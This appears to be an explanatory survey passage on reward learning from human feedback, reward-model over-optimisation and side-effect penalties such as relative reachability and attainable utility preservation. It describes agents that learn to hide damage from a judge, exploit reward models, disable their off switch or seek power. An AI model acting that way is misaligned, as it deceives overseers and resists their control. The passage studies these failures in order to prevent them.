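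Adding the learned reward to a hand-written one raised the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision from 67.5% to 77.5%, a modest gain in a two-dimensional world. The designers chose which measurements the reward model received, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The reasons people gave could therefore help determine how much each measurement counted, but could not add one that the designers had left out.

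In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) mathematically analyze learning from comparisons of whole episodes. Two numbers describe the judge: how consistently the judge chooses the episode that looks better, and how well the judge knows the true reward. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and environments. In each round it draws two samples from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks the judge which did better.

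They prove an upper limit on how much reward the final policy loses, and the limit shrinks as the number of rounds grows. But the theorem applies only to worlds with finitely many states, and for starting data of a given quality, the limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. A 10-by-10 grid with one movable box has fewer than 10,000 states. A camera image of a flat has too many possible values to list, so the theorem provides practically no guarantee for a general agent.

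### How much optimisation can a reward model bear?

The frozen reward models in Atari became misleading when an agent optimised them too hard. This effect is called over-optimisation, and the most careful measurements of it come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model in place of human judges and treating its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

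They tracked how far the policy had moved from where it started. Their measure $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Under RL, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score rises at first because the reward model is roughly right. It peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls, even though the reward model's own score keeps rising. If the formula still holds that far out, the policy is back at its original gold score when it has moved $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as far as the peak. Beyond that point training has made it worse than it was at the beginning.

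Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher score, but it did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. This is mildly encouraging for scaling, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues add that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that their formulas may fail for models that are.

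The formula also helps explain why fresh labels worked in Atari. Suppose people label new behaviour and the researchers retrain the reward model $k$ times, at equal distances along the way. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, the final score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k),$$

and the peak moves $k$ times further out. Ten rounds would let the policy travel ten times as far before its true score declines. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

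*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much $M$ comparisons can improve a policy at all. They prove that the possible gain grows roughly like

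$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the designer allows. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a large reward model again acting as the judge, and the best achievable gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain is simply proportional to this quantity, 500 times as many comparisons increase it by only about 40%. The safe amount of optimisation also grows very slowly, since $K$ should increase in line with $\log M$.

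This would severely limit a superlearner, but a general agent might face a more favourable situation than the one the theory describes. The theory treats the quality of each possible response as independent of all the others, so comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. But a robot's reward model should be able to learn from a broken vase that broken glasses are bad too. The theory also assumes a fixed set of comparisons, chosen without regard to how good the responses are. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested human judges or policies that undergo training. They do show that collecting more labels of the same kind is a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimise.

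Limiting $K$ has another drawback for an agent trained in simulation. A language model starts out competent because it has learned to imitate human text, so a policy that stays close to the starting point will still be useful. An agent that starts with random movements must change its policy a great deal to become useful, so it depends even more on people to keep correcting the reward model.

### What the judge cannot see

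Most of the methods so far treat wrong labels as random mistakes. Agnihotri and colleagues also allow for a judge who knows the true reward imperfectly, but not for one who sees only part of what happened. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out another kind of error, where an option only appears to be what the judge wants and the judge picks it. They cite an example from Christiano and colleagues, in which a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so.

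*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem for judges who see only part of the situation. It proves that learning from their feedback can produce deception, in which the agent makes things look better than they are, and overjustification, in which it spends effort on impressing the judge at the expense of the task.

Suppose a delivered cup is worth 1 point and a broken vase is worth −5, and the judge sees the living room through one camera. In both clips, the robot breaks the vase and delivers the cup. In the first, the pieces lie in view, so the judge values the clip at −4. In the second, the robot has pushed them behind the sofa, so the judge sees a delivered cup and a clean floor and values the clip at 1. According to the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge will prefer the second clip 99% of the time. The reward model then fits its data correctly by assigning 5 points to hiding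 the pieces. Carrying every clean cup past the camera before putting it away would be overjustification.

More labels would only make the reward model more confident, and labelling during training would not help, because judges would still prefer clips where the damage is out of sight. A more capable agent is likely to find the camera's blind spots sooner, as it would gaps in a cost function. It can learn to exploit them without intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever the judges prefer.

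*When Your AIs Deceive You* also considers a remedy that mathematically models what the judge could and could not see. A label from someone who saw only the front of the sofa then counts as evidence about the front. This improved performance in proof-of-concept experiments, and a theorem shows that the approach tolerates some error. However, it requires a good model of what the judge sees and what the judge believes about the rest, which the paper treats as a major conceptual difficulty.

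A simulator makes the problem easier because developers can replay a scene from any angle and give the judge a list of every object that moved. None of the 3D studies went that far, and Abramson and colleagues' raters watched from the agent's own viewpoint. Extra views help only if the judge looks at the right one, which in a large enough world requires knowing where to look. The advantage also disappears when the agent leaves the simulator.

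### After the clip has ended

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to "only decide on events you actually witness". These instructions keep labels consistent, but a robot that leaves a cup on the edge of the table looks fine if the clip ends before the cup falls.

An agent trained on short clips can still learn to avoid harm that comes later. If another clip shows a cup smashing on the floor, people will reject it and the reward model will learn to penalise the smash. The RL algorithm maximises reward over time, not only within a clip, so it can trace the penalty back to when the robot put the cup down. How far back depends on the discount factor, $\gamma$. With the Atari settings of 15 steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 10 seconds away keeps 22% of its weight, but one a minute away has almost none. A designer who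 cares about later consequences can choose a $\gamma$ closer to 1.

Comparing clips can teach an agent to avoid harm only if someone eventually sees that harm in a clip and recognises it as bad. Some harm is recognisable only to someone who knows what happened earlier. The Atari reward models received only four frames at a time, and a model like that cannot distinguish a flat whose vase the robot has thrown away from one that never had a vase. A network with memory could, but the judges were told not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. Other harm, such as a floor ruined over several months by a cleaning fluid, is too slow to appear in any simulated episode.

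Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. If people compared whole two-minute XLand episodes, 5,500 comparisons would take about 370 hours of viewing instead of about five. Each comparison would still provide only one choice as feedback on four minutes of play.

Marking progress within a recording gives more detail but has its own short-term bias. Abramson and colleagues warn that people may mark what is easy to judge locally, making an agent reluctant to take steps that look like setbacks, even when it can't reach the goal without them. To clear a blocked cupboard, for instance, the robot may first have to cover the floor with the contents, and each step could earn a negative mark.

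### Strategies that no judge understands, and a proposed reply

Experts first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake, so it too would probably have received a negative mark. If people had trained AlphaGo by judging its moves, it might have learned not to play this one. Judging only the result would have avoided that, because anyone can check who won a game of Go. The instruction to look for better events rather than better plans has the same advantage, because a person can see that the flat is clean and the vase intact without knowing why the strategy works.

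Outside games, results can be as hard to judge as plans. If an agent redesigns a power grid, a layperson can see that the lights are on but not whether the grid would survive a storm. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise unsafe states, or at least a wider set of states that includes them. They consider this assumption reasonable for current tasks but possibly too strong for future systems, which might interfere with their own reward in ways people cannot recognise.

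*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes a reply called recursive reward modelling. People first use reward learning to train agents on tasks that are easy to judge and that make the agents useful as assistants. These assistants then help people judge agents on harder tasks, and some of those agents become assistants for the next level. In the flat, one assistant might learn to list every object that differs between the start and the end of a recording. A person can check the list against the video, and is much more likely to notice pieces of a vase behind the sofa with its help. For the power grid, one assistant could simulate storms while another looked for weak lines, and an engineer would judge the design from their reports.

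The idea works only if judging is easier than doing at every level, so that each judge can rely on slightly weaker assistants, and if errors don't accumulate. If each level were right 95% of the time and passed its mistakes on undetected, five levels would be right only 77% of the time. Accuracy would be higher if people caught some of the mistakes at each level, but an assistant trained on human approval might also learn to produce reports that merely look thorough, which would recreate the hidden vase problem one level up.

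The experiments described here provide little evidence for or against recursive reward modelling, in which one trained agent helps people judge another. They show that a reward model can learn a task from human judgments, which Gao and colleagues call a first step towards it, but none of them tests the recursive part. Gao and colleagues regard recursive reward modelling as a way to reduce the gap between what judges choose and what they intend, though they say it has theoretical limitations. Rahtz and colleagues list it among the kinds of research needed to deal with tampering that people cannot see, but did not try it.

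An agent that learns only in simulation would also make an awkward assistant. It could learn to highlight part of a video or replay a scene from a better angle, but it couldn't explain in words why a design is dangerous. Pretrained language models could write the explanations, much as Gemini models already score SIMA 2's attempts, but the judgments would then depend on a system trained on human text.

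## How can an agent be penalised for side effects nobody listed?

A cost function covers only the harms its designer listed, and a reward model learns only about damage a judge saw. Besides the vase, the household robot could damage the carpet, the cat or the laptop on the edge of the table, and no designer could complete the list. An impact measure is meant to make the list unnecessary by penalising changes of any kind.

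Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the difference between them, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent walks around a vase because the detour takes only a little longer. It still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because it can't get the reward otherwise. The designer doesn't have to think of vases or eggs in advance, but does have to choose a baseline and a measure of difference.

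### Why not penalise every change?

The simplest penalty counts every difference between the world's current state and its starting state. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tested this on a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, many of which collapse after a small disturbance. The reward has no term for these, but a hidden score measures how much the agent has disturbed them.

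In one task, the agent had to remove red cells while spawners kept creating yellow cells at random. Without a penalty for side effects, it completed 76% of the task, and its disturbance score for the yellow patterns was 0.09, about what chance would produce. Wainwright and Eckersley then penalised the agent 0.5 points for every cell that differed from its starting value. The yellow score rose to 0.91 because the agent now destroyed new yellow cells to restore the original board. The score for the green patterns fell only from 0.28 to 0.23. With a penalty of 1.5 points per cell, the agent completed 1% of its task.

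A robot penalised for any difference from the starting state would have a reason to stop its owner from eating dinner, since the food on the plate is part of that state. It would also receive no larger a penalty for wedging a box permanently into a corner than for moving it the same distance across the floor. The first problem comes from using the starting state as the baseline and the second from how the difference is measured, so a designer can correct them separately.

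### What should the designer compare the world with?

An alternative is the inaction baseline, the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The owner would have eaten dinner anyway, so the robot isn't penalised for the empty plate. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent only has to walk to a goal while a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents under the two most discriminating penalties took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, but left it alone when the baseline was inaction.

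The inaction baseline can instead lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

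*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. The baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalised at most once for rescuing the vase, and putting it back would only add another penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, this baseline prevented both offsetting and interference with the sushi.

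A comparison after a single step misses delayed harm. When an agent drops a vase from a high window, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline already includes the broken vase. The software therefore has to compare two predicted futures, one where the agent takes the action and then stands idle, and one where it stands idle instead.

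*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that even this is not enough. Suppose the robot has to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the front door stays open. The software predicts the broken vase as soon as the robot opens the door, and penalises the robot immediately. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove this penalty. Once the robot is outside, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so walking away adds no further penalty. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the robot would have a reason to go back and close the door.

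Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. The first is good and the second is bad only because of the purpose of the task, which no baseline contains. The 2020 paper recommends the ordinary inaction baseline and relies on the reward to protect the result of the task. If the designer rewards the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, the agent has no reason to put it back.

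Both inaction baselines also rest on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues gave the counterexample of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car would not count as a side effect when compared with a crash. Wainwright and Eckersley add that the agent might take its hands off the wheel because that seems the least disruptive action.

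A simulator makes these comparisons much easier, because software can copy the world and run the copy with the same chance events while the agent stands still. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of days. The robot should not interfere on those days and should leave the vase intact on the others, so the right comparison is with the same day, not an average day. Krakovna and colleagues write in 2020 that it is unclear how to make this comparison outside a simulation. A robot in a real flat would have to predict what would have happened without it, and any errors in that prediction would make the penalty inaccurate.

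### How large is a change?

Earlier researchers had measured deviation by whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. It fails in Leike and colleagues' box gridworld for the same reason. Even if the agent takes the longer route and pushes the box aside, it ends up on the far side of the box and can never restore the exact starting position. Since it receives the full penalty either way, it takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner.

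Relative reachability, the measure from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

which is 1 if the agent is already there, less if $y$ is far away, and 0 if $y$ is out of reach. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all $K$ states of the world, with any gain counted as zero:

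$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} \max\bigl(0,\; R(s'_t;y) - R(s_t;y)\bigr).$$

Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while far fewer states are lost by pushing it aside. Agents penalised using this measure chose the safe route under all three baselines.

When there are many similar objects, the average penalises each breakage less than the one before. Suppose a room contains three vases and nothing else that can change, and set $\gamma_r$ to 1 so that distance doesn't matter. Each vase is intact or broken, which gives eight states. After the robot breaks one vase, four of the eight are out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25 and the third 0.125. In a shop with a hundred vases, the eleventh breakage would add about a thousandth as much to the penalty as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight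 than others, perhaps with weights learned from human judgments, but then people would again have to say what matters.

The exact calculation is also impractical in large worlds, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. A world with 10,000 states has 100 million such pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact form is intractable beyond gridworlds and propose using a set of representative states. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a 2021 method that needs less computation and learns to recognise irreversible changes from the order of observations. An agent that has often seen a vase become shards, but never the reverse, can infer that the change is irreversible.

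### Preserving the ability to achieve other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve a few auxiliary goals. These goals can be random, the agent doesn't have to pursue them, and the method doesn't require a survey of all states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) explains the hope that an agent that remains able to achieve random goals should also remain able to achieve the correct goal, which the designer failed to specify. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor.

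Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward for auxiliary goal $i$ that the agent could still collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued that goal as well as possible from then on. Let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward with $n$ auxiliary goals as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

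Suppose the robot's auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase and to vacuum the floor, and treat each route to the dishwasher as a single action. The shortcut earns 1.0 and breaks the vase. This changes the attainable value of the flower goal by 0.8 and, because of the shards, that of the vacuuming goal by 0.4. The detour earns 0.7 and changes each value by 0.1. After the penalty, the options are worth:

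- shortcut: $1.0 - 0.6\lambda$
- detour: $0.7 - 0.1\lambda$
- doing nothing: $0$

The robot takes the shortcut if $\lambda$ is below 0.6, takes the detour if $\lambda$ is between 0.6 and 7, and does nothing if $\lambda$ is above 7. If a sofa blocks the detour, the shortcut is worthwhile only for $\lambda$ below about 1.7, so a robot with a $\lambda$ of 3 would leave the cups where they are. The owner might prefer that, or might not care about the vase at all, and the formula can't determine which. A general agent would face a different range of workable weights in every task.

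The penalty for reversible changes stays small. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the attainable values of the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the discount factor of 0.97 used in the 2020 experiments, a change that takes five steps to undo can shift the value by up to 4.7, and an irreversible change can shift it by up to 33.

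Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be shut down will soon be unable to achieve anything. If it disables the switch, it becomes better able to achieve every auxiliary goal than if it had done nothing, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't deter it. But penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making changes that people want, as Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper.

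Turner and colleagues tested these choices in 2019 on five small boards. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a worker. A tick means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
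| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AUP, inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, no look-ahead | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, full version | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The full version looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalised gains, so the table supports those design choices more than it supports auxiliary goals. The more surprising result was that random goals worked at all. Five were enough on the crate board, which suggests that an action that makes one goal harder to reach usually does the same to many others.

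Without look-ahead, the penalty can miss a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the off-switch at the next step, and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is calculated as if it will. Disabling the off-switch immediately therefore appears to change the attainable value by only 1 point. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250 points.

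### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper derives a similar penalty from a simple observation: side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore receives a bonus for being able to complete a future task drawn at random. Each possible future task $i$ is to reach some goal state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps this takes from state $s$. The bonus is

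$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}\right],$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, $\beta$ is the importance of future tasks, and $D(s_T)$ is 1 at the end of the current task and $1-\gamma$ before that.

On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to take the sushi from the customer, because someone might want it for a future task. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by imagining a second agent that did nothing during the current task. Both agents then set off for the same goal state, and the real one gets credit only when both have arrived:

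$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}\right].$$

If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the idle agent can never complete a task that requires the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this comparison removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events. In such worlds, the bonus also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

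In the gridworld tests, agents with the exact bonus and the idle-agent comparison left the sushi alone, avoided a vase, and pushed the box aside instead of into the corner. They also collected two coins without trapping either of two boxes. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start pushed both boxes into positions they couldn't be moved back from, because it could no longer return once it had collected a coin.

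The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. A small neural network that estimated the bonus could handle this board but was less reliable. With the network, 12% of the unpenalised agent's side effects remained in the vase world, 22% in the box world, 26% with two boxes and 35% with three. These boards are all tiny, so the rise suggests the network would do worse in larger worlds. But Krakovna and colleagues used only a single hidden layer of 30 units, and a better network might do much better.

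### From dozens of states to billions

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's 2020 experiments in SafeLife are the main test of whether an impact measure can work in a larger world. The earlier gridworlds each had dozens of states, one possible side effect and mostly immediate consequences. SafeLife has billions of states and many things to damage, and a small disturbance can spread for a long time.

A goal that assigns a random reward to every state would be far too hard to learn in such a world. The researchers therefore used a single auxiliary goal that came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The training had three stages:

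1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the autoencoder learned to compress each view of the board into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make this number large. Nobody chose what it should represent.
2. For a million steps, a second network learned how well the agent could pursue this goal from different situations.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its real task with the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

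The table compares the result with the same RL algorithm, PPO, trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns among spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance, but AUP did not reduce it in three of the four tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* suggests that rewards were higher because the AUP penalty may have accidentally guided the agent towards useful behaviour. The paper also reports tests of a penalty for any change from the starting state. In two of the three tasks without spawners, this penalty led to less damage than AUP but also less reward. In the task with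 spawners, the agent trained with it usually earned no reward.

The size of AUP's benefit is less certain than the table suggests. In separate experiments on the easiest task, with three sets of random levels, AUP with the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 28%. The main comparison also scored agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. Turner and colleagues then trained agents on 16 levels, on 32, and on a new level in every episode. Side effects tended to increase as the levels became more varied, and with the one-number autoencoder, reward fell. They suspect that one number can't adequately describe so many different boards. Still, even the worst AUP settings caused fewer side effects than PPO at every degree of variety, including when each level was new. That is the most encouraging result for a general agent, which would train on far more varied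 worlds.

It is unclear why AUP works. In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight goals did worse than those with one. Turner and colleagues were surprised by this and could not explain it. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random formula, side effects fell by 48% in the task with spawners but only slightly in the other tasks. A developer could not predict from these results which auxiliary goal would limit side effects in a new kind of world.

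The agents' behaviour was also sensitive to the penalty weight, $\lambda$. Agents became more cautious when the final $\lambda$ was 0.5 instead of 0.1, and at higher values they stopped moving. In a simulator, the designer can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, as Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019. This is harder when the agent has thousands of tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a version of AUP that adjusts $\lambda$ during use and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

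AUP doesn't protect anything while the agent is learning. In SafeLife, the agent had no penalty for the first 1.1 million steps, and afterwards it had to cause damage to learn what the penalty was for. An agent that kept learning in a real flat would therefore need a separate method for safe exploration. The SafeLife version also compares actions over a single step, as did the version whose agent disabled its off switch in 2019. SafeLife has no off switch, so the 2020 results don't show whether this weakness persists in a larger world.

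Turner has since revised his view of what such training does. In a note on his post about *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, he calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying a goal, because reward only shapes the network during training. If he is right, a SafeLife agent has learned habits that kept the penalty low on its training levels, and these may or may not carry over to a new world. It is also unclear whether a penalty could restrain an agent capable enough to look for ways around it.

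### Later tests

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) also used SafeLife, but did not repeat the AUP experiment. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, they trained a separate "safe agent" solely to avoid side effects, and penalised the task agent for choosing actions very differently from it. A safe agent trained on one task could guide agents on other tasks without further training. On 100 unseen levels, the method was competitive with a direct penalty for side effects. But the safe agent learned from SafeLife's own step-by-step measure of side effects, so someone still had to define them. Miret and colleagues also found that policies with few side effects often performed poorly because they did very little.

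More training alone does not solve the problem. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) trained agents in SafeLife for 5 to 30 million steps, with no penalty for side effects. Over that range, one algorithm's share of the possible reward rose from 27% to 50%, while its side-effect score changed little, from 0.23 to 0.25. For the more capable algorithm, damage was greatest in episodes with moderate reward and very low in those with full reward. Burden and colleagues suspect that agents do most damage when they only partly know what to do. A skilled agent may wander less and break less by accident, but some of the levels it completed perfectly were probably also easier to complete safely.

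A public code repository, udeepam's *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, adapts AUP to Procgen, a collection of randomly generated video games, but includes no results. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applied a side-effect penalty to language-model agents. The penalty reduced the share of risky favours that harmed an absent team from 43.9% to 24.1%, partly because the agents granted fewer favours.

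## Would a side-effect penalty restrain a highly capable agent?

The agents in SafeLife were too limited to look for a way around their penalty. A highly capable agent might find one, and it could do far more harm than disturbing green patterns. However, Turner designed AUP with advanced agents in mind. His argument for it is more about power (the ability to achieve a wide range of goals) than about small side effects such as broken vases.

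### Power as the route to catastrophe

A broken vase matters to few people besides its owner, but an asteroid strike matters to almost everyone because it leaves people, animals and machines less able to get what they want. In 2020, Turner proposed the catastrophic convergence conjecture to explain why an AI system might cause harm on the larger scale. It holds that when the best policy for a badly chosen goal leads to catastrophe, this is usually because the agent gains power in order to pursue the goal. An agent that makes paperclips might harm people without any hostility toward them, because it could use their steel and electricity to make more paperclips and could make none if they switched it off.

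If the conjecture is right, a designer could prevent most catastrophes by penalising gains in power, without describing what people value. Suppose one plan makes ten paperclips a day. A second also makes ten a day, but the agent quietly takes control of a conglomerate that could make millions. In a third, the agent takes over the planet and does make millions. Counting paperclips would not distinguish the first two plans, but a penalty on gaining power would allow only the first.

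*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which Turner introduced AUP, supports the idea with two theorems. The first is that an agent can't change how well it could achieve its own goal without also changing how well it could achieve some other goal, so a penalty that covered every goal a computer could describe would register the change. The second is that once the penalty is strict enough, the agent no longer gains by preventing its own shutdown. Both proofs concern an idealised agent that can calculate how well it could achieve all of those goals. Practical versions use only one or a few goals, so they may have loopholes.

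Turner published his credences in 2020. He gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true and, if it is true, an 85% chance that an agent that really avoided gaining power would not cause a catastrophe. The product is about 60%. He gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve the side-effects problem for subhuman agents across a very wide range of real tasks. He was most doubtful that catastrophe avoidance has a simple closed-form solution, meaning a formula that a designer could write down, and gave this a 25% chance.

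### Penalising an agent for getting better at its own goal

Staying switched on is a reasonable auxiliary goal for measuring power, since an agent with more resources is harder to switch off. But Turner noticed that a clever agent could gain any amount of power over people without changing the measured value of this goal. It could build a machine that monitors the agent and, whenever the agent starts to pursue survival for its own sake, cuts the agent's chances of survival back to their original level.

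He therefore proposed using the agent's own reward as the auxiliary goal. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(0,\;\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_\varnothing)]\bigr)}{V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $V^*$ is the most reward the agent could earn from a given state onwards, $s_a$ is the state after the action, and $s_\varnothing$ is the state after one step of doing nothing. $Q^*(s,\varnothing)$ is the most reward the agent could earn if it did nothing now and acted as well as possible afterwards.

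Suppose a factory makes 10 paperclips a day for 100 days, and the agent can spend one day acquiring a second factory, which doubles output. If it acquires the factory today, it can make 1,980 paperclips. If it idles today and acquires the factory tomorrow, it can make 1,960. The measured gain in power is only 20, because under the formula the agent can always acquire the factory a day later. The denominator is also 20, so the agent incurs the full penalty of $\lambda$. A normal day's work incurs no penalty, because it leaves the agent no more able to make paperclips in future than an idle day would. Without the second factory the agent makes 1,000 paperclips, so acquiring it adds 980, and the agent leaves it alone if $\lambda$ is above that.

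Suppose the only machine breaks with 50 days left, no second factory is for sale, and a repair takes a day. Repairing it today allows 490 more paperclips, and repairing it tomorrow allows 480. The repair also raises the agent's power by the full measured amount and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so the agent repairs the machine only if $\lambda$ is below 490. No single value of $\lambda$ both permits the repair and prevents the acquisition. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked Turner whether an agent told not to increase its capacity could fix broken machines or find a better source of steel. Turner called these good questions and left them open.

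Krakovna objected to making this version the default because it had been tested only in one small gridworld with an off switch. In that test, the older formula without look-ahead let the agent disable the switch at any penalty weight $\lambda$ up to 1, while the new one let it do so only up to 0.125. The SafeLife results used a random auxiliary goal, so they don't carry over to this version. Krakovna asked for a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. She suspected that as $\lambda$ fell, the agent would switch from doing nothing straight to taking over.

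She also doubted the conjecture. Suppose an AI system earns reward for designing new viruses, and one escapes from the laboratory and kills most people. The escape does not help the system earn reward, so the own-reward penalty does not apply to it, although the penalty does apply when the system reads biology textbooks. Turner had responded to worries about lesser side effects by arguing that a clever agent will avoid angering people who can still switch it off. This gives the agent a reason not to release a virus deliberately, but does little to prevent an accidental release.

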